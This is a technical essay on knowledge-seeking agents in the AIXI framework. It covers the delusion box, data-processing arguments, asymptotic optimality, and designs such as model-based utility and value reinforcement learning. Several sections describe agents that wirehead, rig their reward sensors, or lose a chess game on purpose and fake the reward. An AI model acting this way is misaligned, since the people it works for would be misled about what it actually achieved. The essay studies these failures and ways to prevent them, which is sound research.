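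Together, the environments that contain a box start with far more weight than the one true environment. If their combined weight is about 1/1,000, the agent needs around 10 mistakes to settle on that group, whereas learning the true environment exactly could take 300 mistakes if it takes 300 bits to describe. So the agent can become confident that a box exists long before it can predict what lies behind it. Once it gives more than half its belief to environments with a box, it sets the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and makes no more mistakes.

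Unlike the reward maximiser, both of these agents have to replace their observations of the world, so they can no longer perceive it. Ring and Orseau think this makes their behaviour more like human self-deception.

### The knowledge seeker

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box". Its utility, $-\rho(h)$, rises as the total weight of the environments consistent with its history $h$ falls, so it tries to rule out as much of that weight as it can. Suppose it sets the box to output zeros. Every environment that contains a box produces those zeros, whatever its inner environment, so the agent cannot rule out any of them, and the remaining weight cannot fall below their combined weight. The agent can reduce the remaining weight further, towards that of the true environment alone, by observing the inner environment, so it avoids the box.

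Orseau explained more plainly in the MIRI interview that an agent cannot put new knowledge into its environment, because it already knows what it would be putting there. He suspects that no other non-trivial goal has this property.

The room with the hidden three-bit string illustrates this numerically. Suppose the room contains a box that the agent fully understands, and the bit the agent sees is also its reward. The agent takes its first look while the box runs one of four programs. The box in the last row contains a coin, unlike Ring and Orseau's.

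| Program in the box | Expected reward | Chance of a correct prediction | Shannon utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the bit through | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Swap 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 |

The constant output is the best choice for the reward maximiser and the predictor, and the worst for either kind of knowledge seeker. After three observations, the 2011 utility is still −1 if the output is constant, but rises to −1/8 if the agent observes honestly.

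An entropy-seeking agent gets as much Shannon utility from a coin flip as from a real bit, so it would stay with a box that had a richer random source forever, as it did with the television. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) therefore adds a condition to Statement 4 that the box's programs cannot generate random observations. The original definition meets this condition because $d$ is a function, so the same input always produces the same output, but a real machine could easily violate it. An information-seeking agent does not need the condition because it gains no utility from noise.

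### An exact version of the argument

The argument for Statement 4 covers only programs that wipe out the inner observation completely, but an agent could also choose a program that blurs its observations or hides some of them. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, covers every case. The argument below uses this theorem and is a reconstruction that Ring and Orseau did not present.

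For any policy that uses the box, we can construct an imitator policy that always leaves the box off. At each step, the imitator works out which program $d_t$ the box user would have chosen and computes that program's output on the true observation. It then takes the action $a^e$ that the box user would have taken after seeing that output. The inner environment does not receive $d_t$ as input, so it receives the same actions from both policies and responds in the same way. The imitator therefore has everything the box user would have seen, as well as the original observations.

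Write $\Theta$ for the unknown inner environment, $X$ for the series of original observations and $Y$ for the series that comes out of the box. The expected information gain from a series of observations equals its mutual information with the environment, written $I(\Theta;X)$ or $I(\Theta;Y)$, and *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* defines the knowledge seeker's value in this form. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in $X$ and $Y$ together in two ways:

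$$I(\Theta; X, Y) = I(\Theta; X) + I(\Theta; Y \mid X) = I(\Theta; Y) + I(\Theta; X \mid Y)$$

An agent that has $X$ can calculate $Y$, so seeing $Y$ as well would teach it nothing more about the environment. The term $I(\Theta; Y \mid X)$ is therefore zero, which leaves

$$I(\Theta; X) = I(\Theta; Y) + I(\Theta; X \mid Y) \;\geq\; I(\Theta; Y)$$

*The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) gives the same short proof for data in general. Here the left-hand side is what the imitator expects to learn, $I(\Theta;Y)$ is what the box user expects to learn, and $I(\Theta; X \mid Y)$ is the information the box destroys. Mutual information is never negative, so the imitator always expects to learn at least as much as the box user.

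In the earlier example of a sign with 256 equally likely readings, a box that showed only whether the reading was odd or even would let through 1 bit and destroy 7, and a box with a constant output would destroy all 8.

If every environment is deterministic, the comparison holds in every case as well as on average. When two inner environments produce the same original observations, the box produces the same output for both. The box user therefore cannot refute any inner environment that the imitator has not refuted. This supplies the step missing from Statement 4 for programs that hide only part of the observation.

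The comparison also holds at every step, so it applies to any agent that adds up its information gains over time, as long as it gives later gains no more weight than earlier ones.

### Why the same reasoning fails for reward

The reward maximiser can also leave the delusion box off and calculate that the box would have shown a reward of 1. But this doesn't increase its utility, which depends on the reward it receives as input.

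Information differs from reward because, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on the outcomes themselves. Renaming the outcomes one-to-one leaves it unchanged, and merging some of them can only reduce it. Randomised processing cannot increase it either, which is why the coin in the box does not help.

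David Blackwell made the same distinction between statistical experiments in 1951. He called one experiment "sufficient for" another if someone with data from the first could simulate data from the second without knowing the truth, using random numbers if necessary. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, requires any valid measure of information to respect this relation by rating the first experiment at least as highly as the second. Leaving the box off is "sufficient for" using it in this sense, so the result would still hold if the designer replaced entropy with another measure that met Ginebra's requirements.

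A sufficient experiment is also at least as good for every decision problem in which the loss depends only on the truth and the decision taken. Ginebra notes that this excludes problems in which the loss depends on the observed outcome itself. A gambler choosing between slot machines faces such a problem, because the payout matters for its own sake as well as for what it reveals about the machine. The reward maximiser does too, so a more informative experiment may give it less utility.

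### Ties, tests and other exceptions

The inequality shows that using the box cannot help the agent learn about the inner environment, but the agent may still use it. If the box swaps 0 and 1, the agent can swap them back, so it loses no information and has no preference either way. The same is true of any reversible program, and of any program that removes only noise.

A less harmless tie appears when the agent has nothing left to learn. After three looks it knows the whole string, so a constant output no longer deprives it of any information. Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by the alphabetical order of their actions, so an agent in this position might blind itself permanently because of how its designer labelled the actions.

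The proof also depends on the agent knowing what the box will do. An agent that is unsure can learn by using the box. Suppose the agent in the three-bit room thinks the box is equally likely to work or to be broken. A broken box lets observations through unchanged. On its first look, the agent orders the box to display a 2, which the string cannot contain. If a 2 appears, the agent learns that the box works but misses the hidden bit, so it gains 1 bit. If a 0 or a 1 appears, it learns both that the box is broken and what the hidden bit is, so it gains 2 bits. The average gain is 1.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for an ordinary look, so the agent tries the box first.

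This is reasonable behaviour for an agent that wants to learn about its surroundings, which include the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) says that people, too, can refuse to delude themselves and still experiment with a delusion box to find out how it works. If the agent's beliefs about the box are independent of its beliefs about the inner environment, all its use of the box can add no more to its expected learning than the entropy of its beliefs about the box, which in the example is 1 bit over any length of time.

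For any given step, AIXI's model class includes environments that behave normally except at that step. An agent with this class that covers its eyes therefore always misses evidence about some possibility, however improbable. The class also includes boxes that work normally except at one step, so using the box always tests something. The word "consistently" in Statement 4 therefore matters, because an agent that sometimes used the box would not contradict the statement.

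The imitator depends on two further assumptions. First, the inner environment must ignore $d$, or the imitator cannot copy the box user. If a guard admitted only blindfolded visitors to an archive, for example, an agent might learn more by putting on the blindfold, and the imitator could not get in. Ring and Orseau mention a harsher case when discussing agents that the world can rewrite, where some environments would alter any agent that did not use the box. Second, the imitator must run $d$ itself. An agent with unlimited computing power can do this, but a limited agent could use the box to learn the output of a program that it could not run.

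### How much the original argument established

Ring and Orseau present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, though they give proofs where they can. Hibbard says the first three arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. The thresholds for the reward maximiser and the goal seeker are easy to check, while the argument about the predictor is looser. The case for knowledge seekers depends on Statement 4, which has no threshold.

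It also concerns an "optimal" knowledge seeker, which already knows the true environment and uses it to plan, but whose utility still measures how much its observations would teach an agent that began with the original prior. It resembles a teacher who knows the answer and chooses the demonstrations that would rule out the most wrong ones. Ring and Orseau expect the learning agent to behave similarly in the long run but do not prove it. Orseau's separate 2011 paper on knowledge seekers contains a convergence proof, but only for deterministic environments. The data-processing argument applies directly to an agent that is still learning because it averages over the agent's own uncertainty.

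The 2011 knowledge seeker's horizon can also make it postpone learning forever. The agent maximises only how much it will know a fixed number of steps from now, and that date moves forward with every step. Suppose the date is always 10 steps away and the agent is in the three-bit room, where it needs only three looks to learn the whole string. It can blank out its inputs for this step and still learn the string in time, so it has no reason to prefer looking now. The same is true at the next step, because the date has moved too. If the tie-breaking rule happens to select the box, the agent will always keep it on and plan to look later.

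In this small world, Statement 4 is therefore false as written. The failure requires a world with so little to learn that the agent loses nothing by delaying, and a model class much smaller than AIXI's. Giving earlier knowledge slightly more weight removes the failure, because the agent then loses value when it delays.

The protection depends just as much on what the agent is trying to know. Orseau warned MIRI's interviewer against reading knowledge-seeking as learning to predict all possible futures, because an agent with that goal could delude itself in a different way. It could jump into a trap where every observation was the same whatever it did, and its predictions would then be perfect because it would have destroyed everything that was hard to predict. An agent in the three-bit room could do the same by setting the box to zero and never changing it. It would predict every future observation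 correctly while all eight strings remained equally likely. An information seeker gains nothing from this, because it measures its progress by how far it narrows down those eight possibilities. Orseau and colleagues also showed that their 2013 agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

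## What has been proved about what these agents learn?

Most theorems about knowledge-seeking agents compare the agent in the long run with an informed agent, which has the same utility but already knows the true environment $\mu$. An agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing an action after any history.

### Asymptotic optimality

Let $V^*_\mu(h)$ be the most utility that the informed agent could expect after history $h$, and $V^\pi_\mu(h)$ the utility that the agent's own policy will bring on average from there. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap closes with probability 1:

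$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, contrasted this with a weak version, which requires only that the average gap over the agent's life vanish. A weakly optimal agent may keep making large mistakes, as long as they become rare enough. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no reward maximiser with a deterministic policy can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Such an agent has to keep testing actions that look bad, in case one of them has become good. Each test lowers its reward, so the gap keeps reopening. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, met the strong standard with an agent that explores at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

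A knowledge seeker loses nothing by testing, and Orseau proved in 2011 that the entropy-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports the same result for the information-seeking agent. Orseau's proof covers only a certain class of horizons. Some restriction is necessary, because if an agent's horizon lets it postpone its observations forever, the gap between its value and the optimal value never closes.

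A simplified argument, for an agent that discounts later knowledge geometrically, shows why the result should hold. In a deterministic class, the total prior weight of the environments not yet refuted can only fall, and it cannot fall below the weight of the true one, so it must converge. Once it has nearly converged, the agent's plan would rule out almost none of the remaining weight, so the agent expects almost no information from it. Since the agent chose the most informative plan, no other plan can offer more. The informed agent cannot find a plan that yields much information either. The true environment always keeps at least its prior share of belief, so any plan that would rule out a lot in that environment would also look worthwhile to the uninformed agent.

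This standard is weaker than it sounds because it measures an agent by its own utility. The Shannon agent that watches the 16-symbol television earns 4 bits per step, the most any agent could earn in that room, so it is asymptotically optimal there even though it learns nothing about the string. This cannot happen in deterministic environments, because Shannon utility and information gain coincide in them. Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets zero reward from then on. It also meets the standard, since an informed agent in the same position could do no better.

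### How much is there to learn?

Two bounds limit how much an agent can learn over its whole life. The first concerns one environment at a time. Let $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ be the predictions that the true environment and the mixture make for observation $t$, given the history so far. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, \xi_t) \;\leq\; -\log_2 w_\mu$$

Solomonoff proved the original version in 1978, for a predictor that takes no actions. The proof requires only that the mixture contain $\mu$ with weight $w_\mu$, so that $\xi(h) \geq w_\mu\,\mu(h)$ for every history $h$. The expected divergences of successive steps add up to the average of $\log_2(\mu(h)/\xi(h))$, which is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)$.

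In the three-bit room, the true world has a weight of 1/8, so the limit is 3 bits, which three undistorted observations reach exactly. Under the simplicity prior, the limit equals $K(\mu)$. An agent in an environment that takes 300 bits to describe will therefore accumulate at most 300 bits of expected divergence, even if it runs for ever.

This bound holds whatever the agent does, so it applies equally to AIXI and to an agent that never explores. It limits the agent's errors about what it observes, and an agent can keep those errors low by observing very little.

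The second bound concerns information gain. Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, its expected gain over a lifetime is an average over all of them, weighted by belief. Averaging the limits in the same way gives

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,(-\log_2 w_\nu) = \mathrm{Ent}(w)$$

A policy's total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses this bound for an agent that sometimes explores by handing control to a human mentor. The probability that it hands over control is at most proportional to the expected information gain. Because the total expected gain is finite, that probability goes to zero.

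With a finite model class, the agent has a limited amount of information to gain, at most 3 bits for eight environments and at most 20 bits for a million. If the prior has an entropy of 3 bits, the agent can expect at most 300 steps in its lifetime at which it stands to gain 0.01 bits or more.

The universal prior $2^{-K(\nu)}$ has infinite entropy. One way to see this is to list environments so that the $n$th one displays the number $n$. The prior gives each of them at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any computable rule with a finite sum would give it. One such rule gives the $n$th environment weight $1/(n (\log n)^2)$ from $n = 2$ onwards. The entropy multiplies each weight by its negative logarithm, which is roughly $\log n$, and the resulting terms $1/(n \log n)$ have an infinite sum.

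Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by using $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\varepsilon)}$ instead, with a small positive $\varepsilon$, which makes the entropy finite. This changes the weights of simple environments only slightly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an environment with $K(\nu) = 300$ bits gets one eighth of its original weight, before rescaling.

The first bound is finite for every environment, but the second is an average over environments, and it is infinite because the agent has so much to learn in the complicated ones that their small weights do not keep the average finite. Whichever environment the agent is really in, its prediction errors still have a finite expected total.

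### Actions the agent does not take

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, but it may never correct its mistaken beliefs about actions it doesn't take. The agent that gave up on the risky action too early, for example, correctly predicts its safe reward at every step but never finds out that the risky action could bring more.

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, in any computable environment, noisy or not. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their own agent, and state it exactly. Take any number of steps $m$, any plan $\alpha$ for the next $m$ steps, and any series of events $h'$ that might follow. Then, with probability 1,

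$$\mu^\alpha(h' \mid h_t) - \xi^\alpha(h' \mid h_t) \to 0$$

The superscript means that the agent is assumed to follow $\alpha$, even if it never actually does. The proof uses several lemmas from the 2013 paper, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that seeks only information.

If the prior has finite entropy, the total information the agent can expect to gain is finite. The expected gain from the most informative $m$-step plan must therefore go to zero, because an agent that kept following such plans would otherwise expect to gain more than this total. The expected gain from less informative plans then goes to zero as well. The proof also shows that the agent's belief in the true environment, $w(\mu \mid h)$, is unlikely to fall far. In the true environment, the average of $1/w(\mu \mid h)$ after the next observation is never higher than its present value. By a standard inequality,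 the chance that it ever grows to $k$ times its initial value is at most $1/k$. So this belief has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value.

The last step uses the formula for expected information gain, which is a belief-weighted sum of divergences. One of its terms belongs to the true environment, and no term is negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\alpha \,\|\, \xi^\alpha) \;\leq\; \frac{\text{expected information gain from } \alpha}{w(\mu \mid h)}$$

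The numerator goes to zero and the denominator does not. The mixture's predictions therefore approach the truth for every plan.

The middle step of this argument fails for AIXI. Its plan also eventually becomes uninformative, but AIXI chose that plan to maximize reward, so the plans it rejected could still be informative.

The theorem covers only what can happen from the agent's present position onward. If entering one of two archives permanently locks the other, the agent will learn the contents of only one, and the theorem still holds. The theorem also requires $m$ to be fixed in advance. Cohen and colleagues point out that accurate predictions for every fixed number of steps do not imply accurate predictions over a period that lengthens as the agent ages.

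Although the agent learns what will happen, its beliefs need not converge on a single environment. Two environments that give the same observations under every plan will always keep the same ratio of weights. It can also take a very long time to rule out an environment that differs from the true one only in the distant future.

These results don't give a useful bound on how quickly the agent learns. The proof implies a bound, but it again divides by $w_\mu$, the weight of the true environment. In that environment, the expected number of steps that offer at least $\varepsilon$ bits is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/(\varepsilon\, w_\mu)$. For the three-bit room and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2,400 steps, although the agent needs only three. For an environment of 300 bits, dividing by $w_\mu$ multiplies the bound by about $10^{90}$.

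### Traps

Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps. In such a trap, every observation is the same whatever the agent does, so all its hypotheses make the same prediction. The divergence between them is therefore zero at every later step, and the trap has no value to the agent. A reward maximiser would have no reason to avoid the trap if the constant observation included a high reward.

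The agent avoids a trap because of the information it would forgo, so it should enter one that offers enough information in exchange. Suppose the three-bit room has a door to a vault. On entering, the agent reads a sign worth 8 bits, and after that it never sees anything new. With a discount factor of 0.9, taking the three looks first and then entering is worth 8.5 bits, compared with 8 for entering at once, so the agent takes the looks first. With a factor of 0.8, the first plan is worth only 6.5 bits, so the agent enters at once and never reads the string.

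### Can a bad prior stop a knowledge seeker?

A bad prior can stop AIXI from exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, contains the original theorem on dogmatic priors. For any computable policy whose expected reward stays above some fixed positive amount, there is a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy. AIXI can get stuck in any loop with a nonzero expected reward, or at any slot machine that pays something on average, because it expects no reward if it leaves. The result applies to Bayesian reward maximisers in general.

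Leike and Hutter show that some priors can keep AIXI on a prescribed course forever. They do not extend this result to knowledge seekers, and an exact counterpart looks impossible. Orseau and colleagues designed their agent for arbitrary priors, and their theorem requires it to learn what lies off any prescribed course, which it could not do if it never left. AIXI never has a reason to leave because its rewards can continue at the same rate forever. A knowledge seeker gets less and less information from any one activity, so even a very unpromising alternative eventually offers more.

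A prior can still cause a long delay. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can either flip a coin of unknown bias or walk through a door that locks behind it. It is 99.9 per cent sure that the door leads to a pit where every observation is blank. Otherwise the door leads to a plain room, where there is also nothing more to learn. Walking through would reveal which it is, for an expected gain of 0.011 bits. Each step of waiting discounts this gain by a tenth, so the agent keeps flipping until it expects a flip to yield less than about 0.0011 bits, which takes around 630 flips.

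Then the agent walks through the door, almost certain that it leads to the pit. The trap theorem doesn't protect the agent here, because it can still learn something by falling in. If it had given the plain room a one-in-a-million chance, it would have flipped the coin about 340,000 times first. A sufficiently lopsided prior can make the delay arbitrarily long.

### Could any machine approximate such an agent?

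Leike and Hutter consider an ideal agent useless unless an ordinary computer could at least approach its behaviour in the limit. They proved that approximate versions of both kinds of knowledge seeker meet this requirement. If the agent plans up to a finite, computable date and only has to come within a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ of the best value, it is limit-computable, as AIXI is with the same margin.

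The margin matters when two actions have exactly the same value. A program can approximate both values ever more closely, but its estimates may keep changing which one ranks higher. With a margin, either action is acceptable, so the program can settle on one. For exactly optimal behaviour, Leike and Hutter's proof uses a program that still converges only in the limit and also needs an oracle that determines whether any given program ever halts. They expect that nobody can improve on this.

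The result is useful for the entropy-seeking agent only after a correction, because programs that stop without producing output can make the agent prefer a useless action, as in the earlier example with two environments. Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture at every step so that the probabilities of the possible observations add up to 1. In that example, the informative action then yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while the useless action always yields 0, which gives an entropy of zero.

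Rescaling keeps the mixture computable in the limit. Deleting every program that produces only a finite output would be a more thorough remedy, but Leike and Hutter showed that, for at least some universal machines, no program can compute the resulting mixture even in the limit.

### What the theorems imply for the delusion box

None of these theorems refers to the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau treat in a separate paper. But the theorem on untaken actions applies to any computable environment, including one that contains a delusion box. In such an environment, choosing the box's program is part of the agent's action, so the agent must learn to predict the results of plans such as switching the box off and looking.

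Suppose an information-seeking agent in the three-bit room sets the box to show zeros before its first look and never changes it. Its prediction for an honest look would stay at 1/2 for each bit, while the true environment gives one of them a probability of 1. The theorem rules out such a permanent gap. So the agent cannot stay behind the box forever while it could still learn an appreciable amount from an honest look within any fixed number of steps. Ring and Orseau expected something close to this of a learning agent but did not prove it.

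The conclusion has the same weaknesses as the theorem. It doesn't limit how long the agent can stay deluded, and a prior that makes switching off the box look like a trap could keep the agent deluded for arbitrarily long. The agent can never learn about anything that happened outside during that time and left no trace. The guarantee is weaker still for the version that a computer could approach in the limit. An agent that only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value may leave the box on permanently once everything outside is worth less than $\varepsilon$ to it.

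## Can an agent with another goal have the same protection?

A knowledge-seeking agent is of little use to someone who wants a house cleaned or a chess game won, so it matters whether agents with other goals can also resist the delusion box. Orseau told MIRI in 2013 that knowledge-seeking "may be the only non-trivial utility function" that an agent cannot satisfy by deluding itself, though he was not 100 per cent sure. Hibbard had published a possible counterexample in 2012.

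### Scoring the world instead of the observation

Hibbard began with introspection. He couldn't see his dogs as he wrote, but his mental model of the world led him to judge that they were probably resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. A faked view of happy dogs would have made that model less accurate without making the dogs any happier. A model-based utility function applies the same idea to an artificial agent.

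The agent spends a training period learning a model $q$ of its environment, which can contain hidden variables as well as observations. It then switches to a utility function that the designer wrote in advance as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and matches the description to variables in the learned model. Because the agent cannot see the hidden variables, it averages over the values $z$ that they might have, given its history:

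$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

One of Hibbard's examples has a hidden variable $s$ that is either true or false. A fair coin flip resets $s$ every fourth step, and it keeps its value in between. At each step the agent guesses the next value of $s$ and scores 1 if it is right. With the box off, the agent's display shows $s$, so it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half of the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The box can make the display show anything, but it does not change $s$. An agent that leaves the box on loses track of $s$ at the next coin flip, and its average falls to 0.5.

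The agent needs to look only once after each coin flip, so it could leave the box on for the other three steps without doing worse at its goal. Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic environment the agent places no value on further observation once its model is accurate. The same is true of a knowledge seeker with nothing left to learn, but a model-based agent stops valuing observation sooner because it has no use for facts that do not affect its goal.

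Hibbard gives two examples but no general proof, which the imitator from the data-processing argument provides. The imitator leaves the box off, computes what the box would have shown, and sends the inner environment the same actions as the box user. The inner environment then goes through the same states, so any utility that depends only on those states and actions is the same for both agents. No plan that uses the box can therefore beat the best plan that leaves it off. Orseau's suggestion is too strong, because every goal that depends only on the inner environment's states and actions removes the incentive for self-delusion, as long as the box's setting doesn't affect the inner environment.

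Hibbard sees no conflict with Ring and Orseau's results, because those results concern utilities defined only from observations, whereas a model-based utility also depends on the agent's actions. It must depend on them because a display that reads "true" is evidence about $s$ only if the agent did not set it to read "true". But this is not enough to protect an agent, since the prediction seeker's utility also depends on its actions and that agent still uses the box.

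Hibbard objects that knowledge seekers have "very specialized utility and temporal discount functions", while designers need a method that works for many kinds of agent. His point about discounting applies to the 2011 agent, which values only what it will know at a single future date. It is weaker against the information-seeking agent, which can use ordinary geometric discounting. His point about utility still holds, because nobody can instruct a pure knowledge seeker to do anything but seek knowledge.

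### When the model is wrong

A model-based utility requires the designer to know something about the environment in advance. The designer can program the whole model for chess, and can at least describe people, buildings or pollution levels in the physical world well enough for the agent to recognise them. Hibbard accepts that the method is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment, but a knowledge seeker can handle that case. Even a careful description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. The agent then fails, or keeps learning in case it finds a match.

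In the 2013 note on wireheading, Hibbard argues that an inaccurate model causes failures much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. But an inaccurate model can also reintroduce wireheading. If the example agent's model has no hidden variable behind the display, "the variable that is observed" matches the display itself. The agent then sets the display to read "true", guesses "true" every time and expects to score 1 instead of 0.875.

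Hibbard's agent avoids this mistake because it experiments with the box during training. It switches the box on for a step or two, switches it off, and finds that the display returns to its earlier value, so something behind the display must have stored that value. An agent that had only used the box for four steps or more would find a new random value each time, so it would have no evidence that anything had persisted, and a simplicity prior would favour the model without a hidden variable.

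Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over the world's state could be "the number on my reward sensor". An agent with that utility would tamper with the sensor. The utility function therefore has to depend on the world's state but ignore the state of the delusion box.

### Reward as evidence

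Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of rewards, which spare the designer from having to describe the goal. In their scheme, a person or program called the principal has a utility function $u^*$ that the agent does not know. The agent's action leads to a state $s$, and the principal responds with an inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent receives only

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where $d_s$ is the self-delusion function, which describes how the agent's sensor treats the reward in that state. An honest sensor passes the reward through unchanged, while a rigged one might always return 1. The agent tries to maximise $u^*$, and uses $r$ only as evidence about what $u^*$ is.

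This is not enough to prevent wireheading, as Everitt and Hutter show with a chess example. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to the hypothesis that the principal values a loss at −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that the principal values it at +1. Under both hypotheses, the principal values a neutral position at 0. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to show 1, only the second hypothesis fits the reading. The agent would then conclude that the principal wanted it to lose, so it gives the plan a value of 1, the highest possible. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions such an agent behaves exactly like a reward maximiser.

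The agent's mistake is to plan on being persuaded by a reading that it has arranged itself. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two probabilities. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will show $r$ in state $s$, allowing for any tampering. $C(r \mid s)$ is the total weight of the utility functions that assign the value $r$ to that state. The agent may take an action only if the two agree for every reward and every state that the action might lead to:

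$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In the rigged loss, the sensor is certain to show 1, but the agent gives only 1/3 to the hypothesis that a loss is worth 1, so the rule forbids the action. An honest loss is allowed and has a value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers it. In general, a permitted action is worth the utility that the agent's existing beliefs lead it to expect:

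$$\sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{u} C(u)\, u(s)$$

where $C(u)$ is the agent's prior belief in the utility function $u$. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The designer does not need to list the actions that count as tampering. In a small test with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent with only honest states to choose from.

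The protection comes from a restriction on the agent's actions, whereas a knowledge seeker avoids the box because using it would lower its utility. The restriction also has several costs:

- The two sets of beliefs must agree whenever the sensor is honest, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to guarantee this. If the beliefs are slightly off, a rule that demands exact equality could forbid honest actions too.
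- The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.
- Some tampering passes the test. Both hypotheses value the neutral position at 0, so the rule permits a sensor that is stuck at 0 there.

Everitt and Hutter assume that tampering takes deliberate effort, so an agent with no incentive to tamper is unlikely to do it. They also expect their agent to prefer an informative signal, and cite the data-processing inequality as a reason.

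*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a later paper that Orseau co-wrote, reached a more pessimistic result about treating reward as evidence. In its example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Even if the robot knows that some rewards are false, it may be unable to tell whether the false ones come from the shower or from baking cakes. For any hypothesis about the true rewards, there is another in which good and bad are swapped and the sensor errors exactly compensate. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other.

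Assumptions about the sensor do not necessarily solve the problem. In one class of environments, at most two states have false rewards, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximises its expected true reward can still fall short of the best policy by an average of 0.9 per step if there are ten states it cannot trust. Everitt and colleagues conclude that such agents are "not fail-safe". They propose letting the agent learn about the reward in one state while it is in another, for example from stories or from a person's evaluation. If at most one state corrupts its readings, observing a reward from three different states is enough, because at least two of the readings will be right.

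A knowledge seeker avoids this difficulty because it computes its utility from its own beliefs and does not have to estimate anyone else's. It cannot find out which of two mirror-image hypotheses is true either, but its utility does not depend on which one is.

### A theory for any goal

Wyeth and Hutter generalised AIXI in 2025 to any continuous utility function and proved that a best policy always exists. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. Without continuity, a best policy may not exist. For example, if an agent can collect a single reward of $1 - 1/t$ by acting at step $t$, it always does better by acting one step later.

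They call knowledge seekers, which are driven by an intrinsic desire for surprise, "a particularly interesting example" of alternative utilities, and say that their framework includes these agents. Whether it does depends on how the agent counts its knowledge. In the three-bit room, the total an agent learns is not a continuous function of its history, because an agent that has not looked for a million steps could still end up with either 0 bits or 3. Discounting later gains makes the function continuous. The theorem that a best policy exists applies equally to reward maximisers, so the existence of a best policy does not determine whether that policy uses a delusion box.

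### Curiosity in bursts

A designer might instead keep the reward and add exploration, as Lattimore did with BayesExp. This agent explores in bursts when the expected information gain exceeds a shrinking threshold $\varepsilon_t$. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a burst lasts until the remaining steps carry no more than a share $\varepsilon_t$ of the total discounted weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.01, a burst lasts 44 steps. Between bursts, the agent maximises reward and checks the threshold again after every step. It needs bursts because some experiments, such as walking down a corridor to read a sign, take many steps to produce any information. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) showed that carefully combining a reward-maximising policy with an exploring one gives the best possible worst-case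 guarantee on how much experience the agent needs.

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, is the randomly exploring agent with which Cohen and colleagues met the strong standard of asymptotic optimality in 2019. At every step, it considers the most informative plans of every length $m$, including plans that it could have started earlier. It takes the next action of a given plan with probability

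$$\min\left\{ \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}} \right\}$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the plan's expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It is 1/2 for a one-step plan and 1/36 for each step of a three-step plan, and the agent has to make a separate random choice to continue at every step. The second term takes over when little is left to learn. With $\eta = 1$, a plan that offers 0.01 units of information has at most a 1 per cent chance of being the one followed.

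Cohen and colleagues tested Inq in simulated grids where one cell dispensed a reward three times out of four. Inq performed about as well as BayesExp. In the larger grid it also beat Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true.

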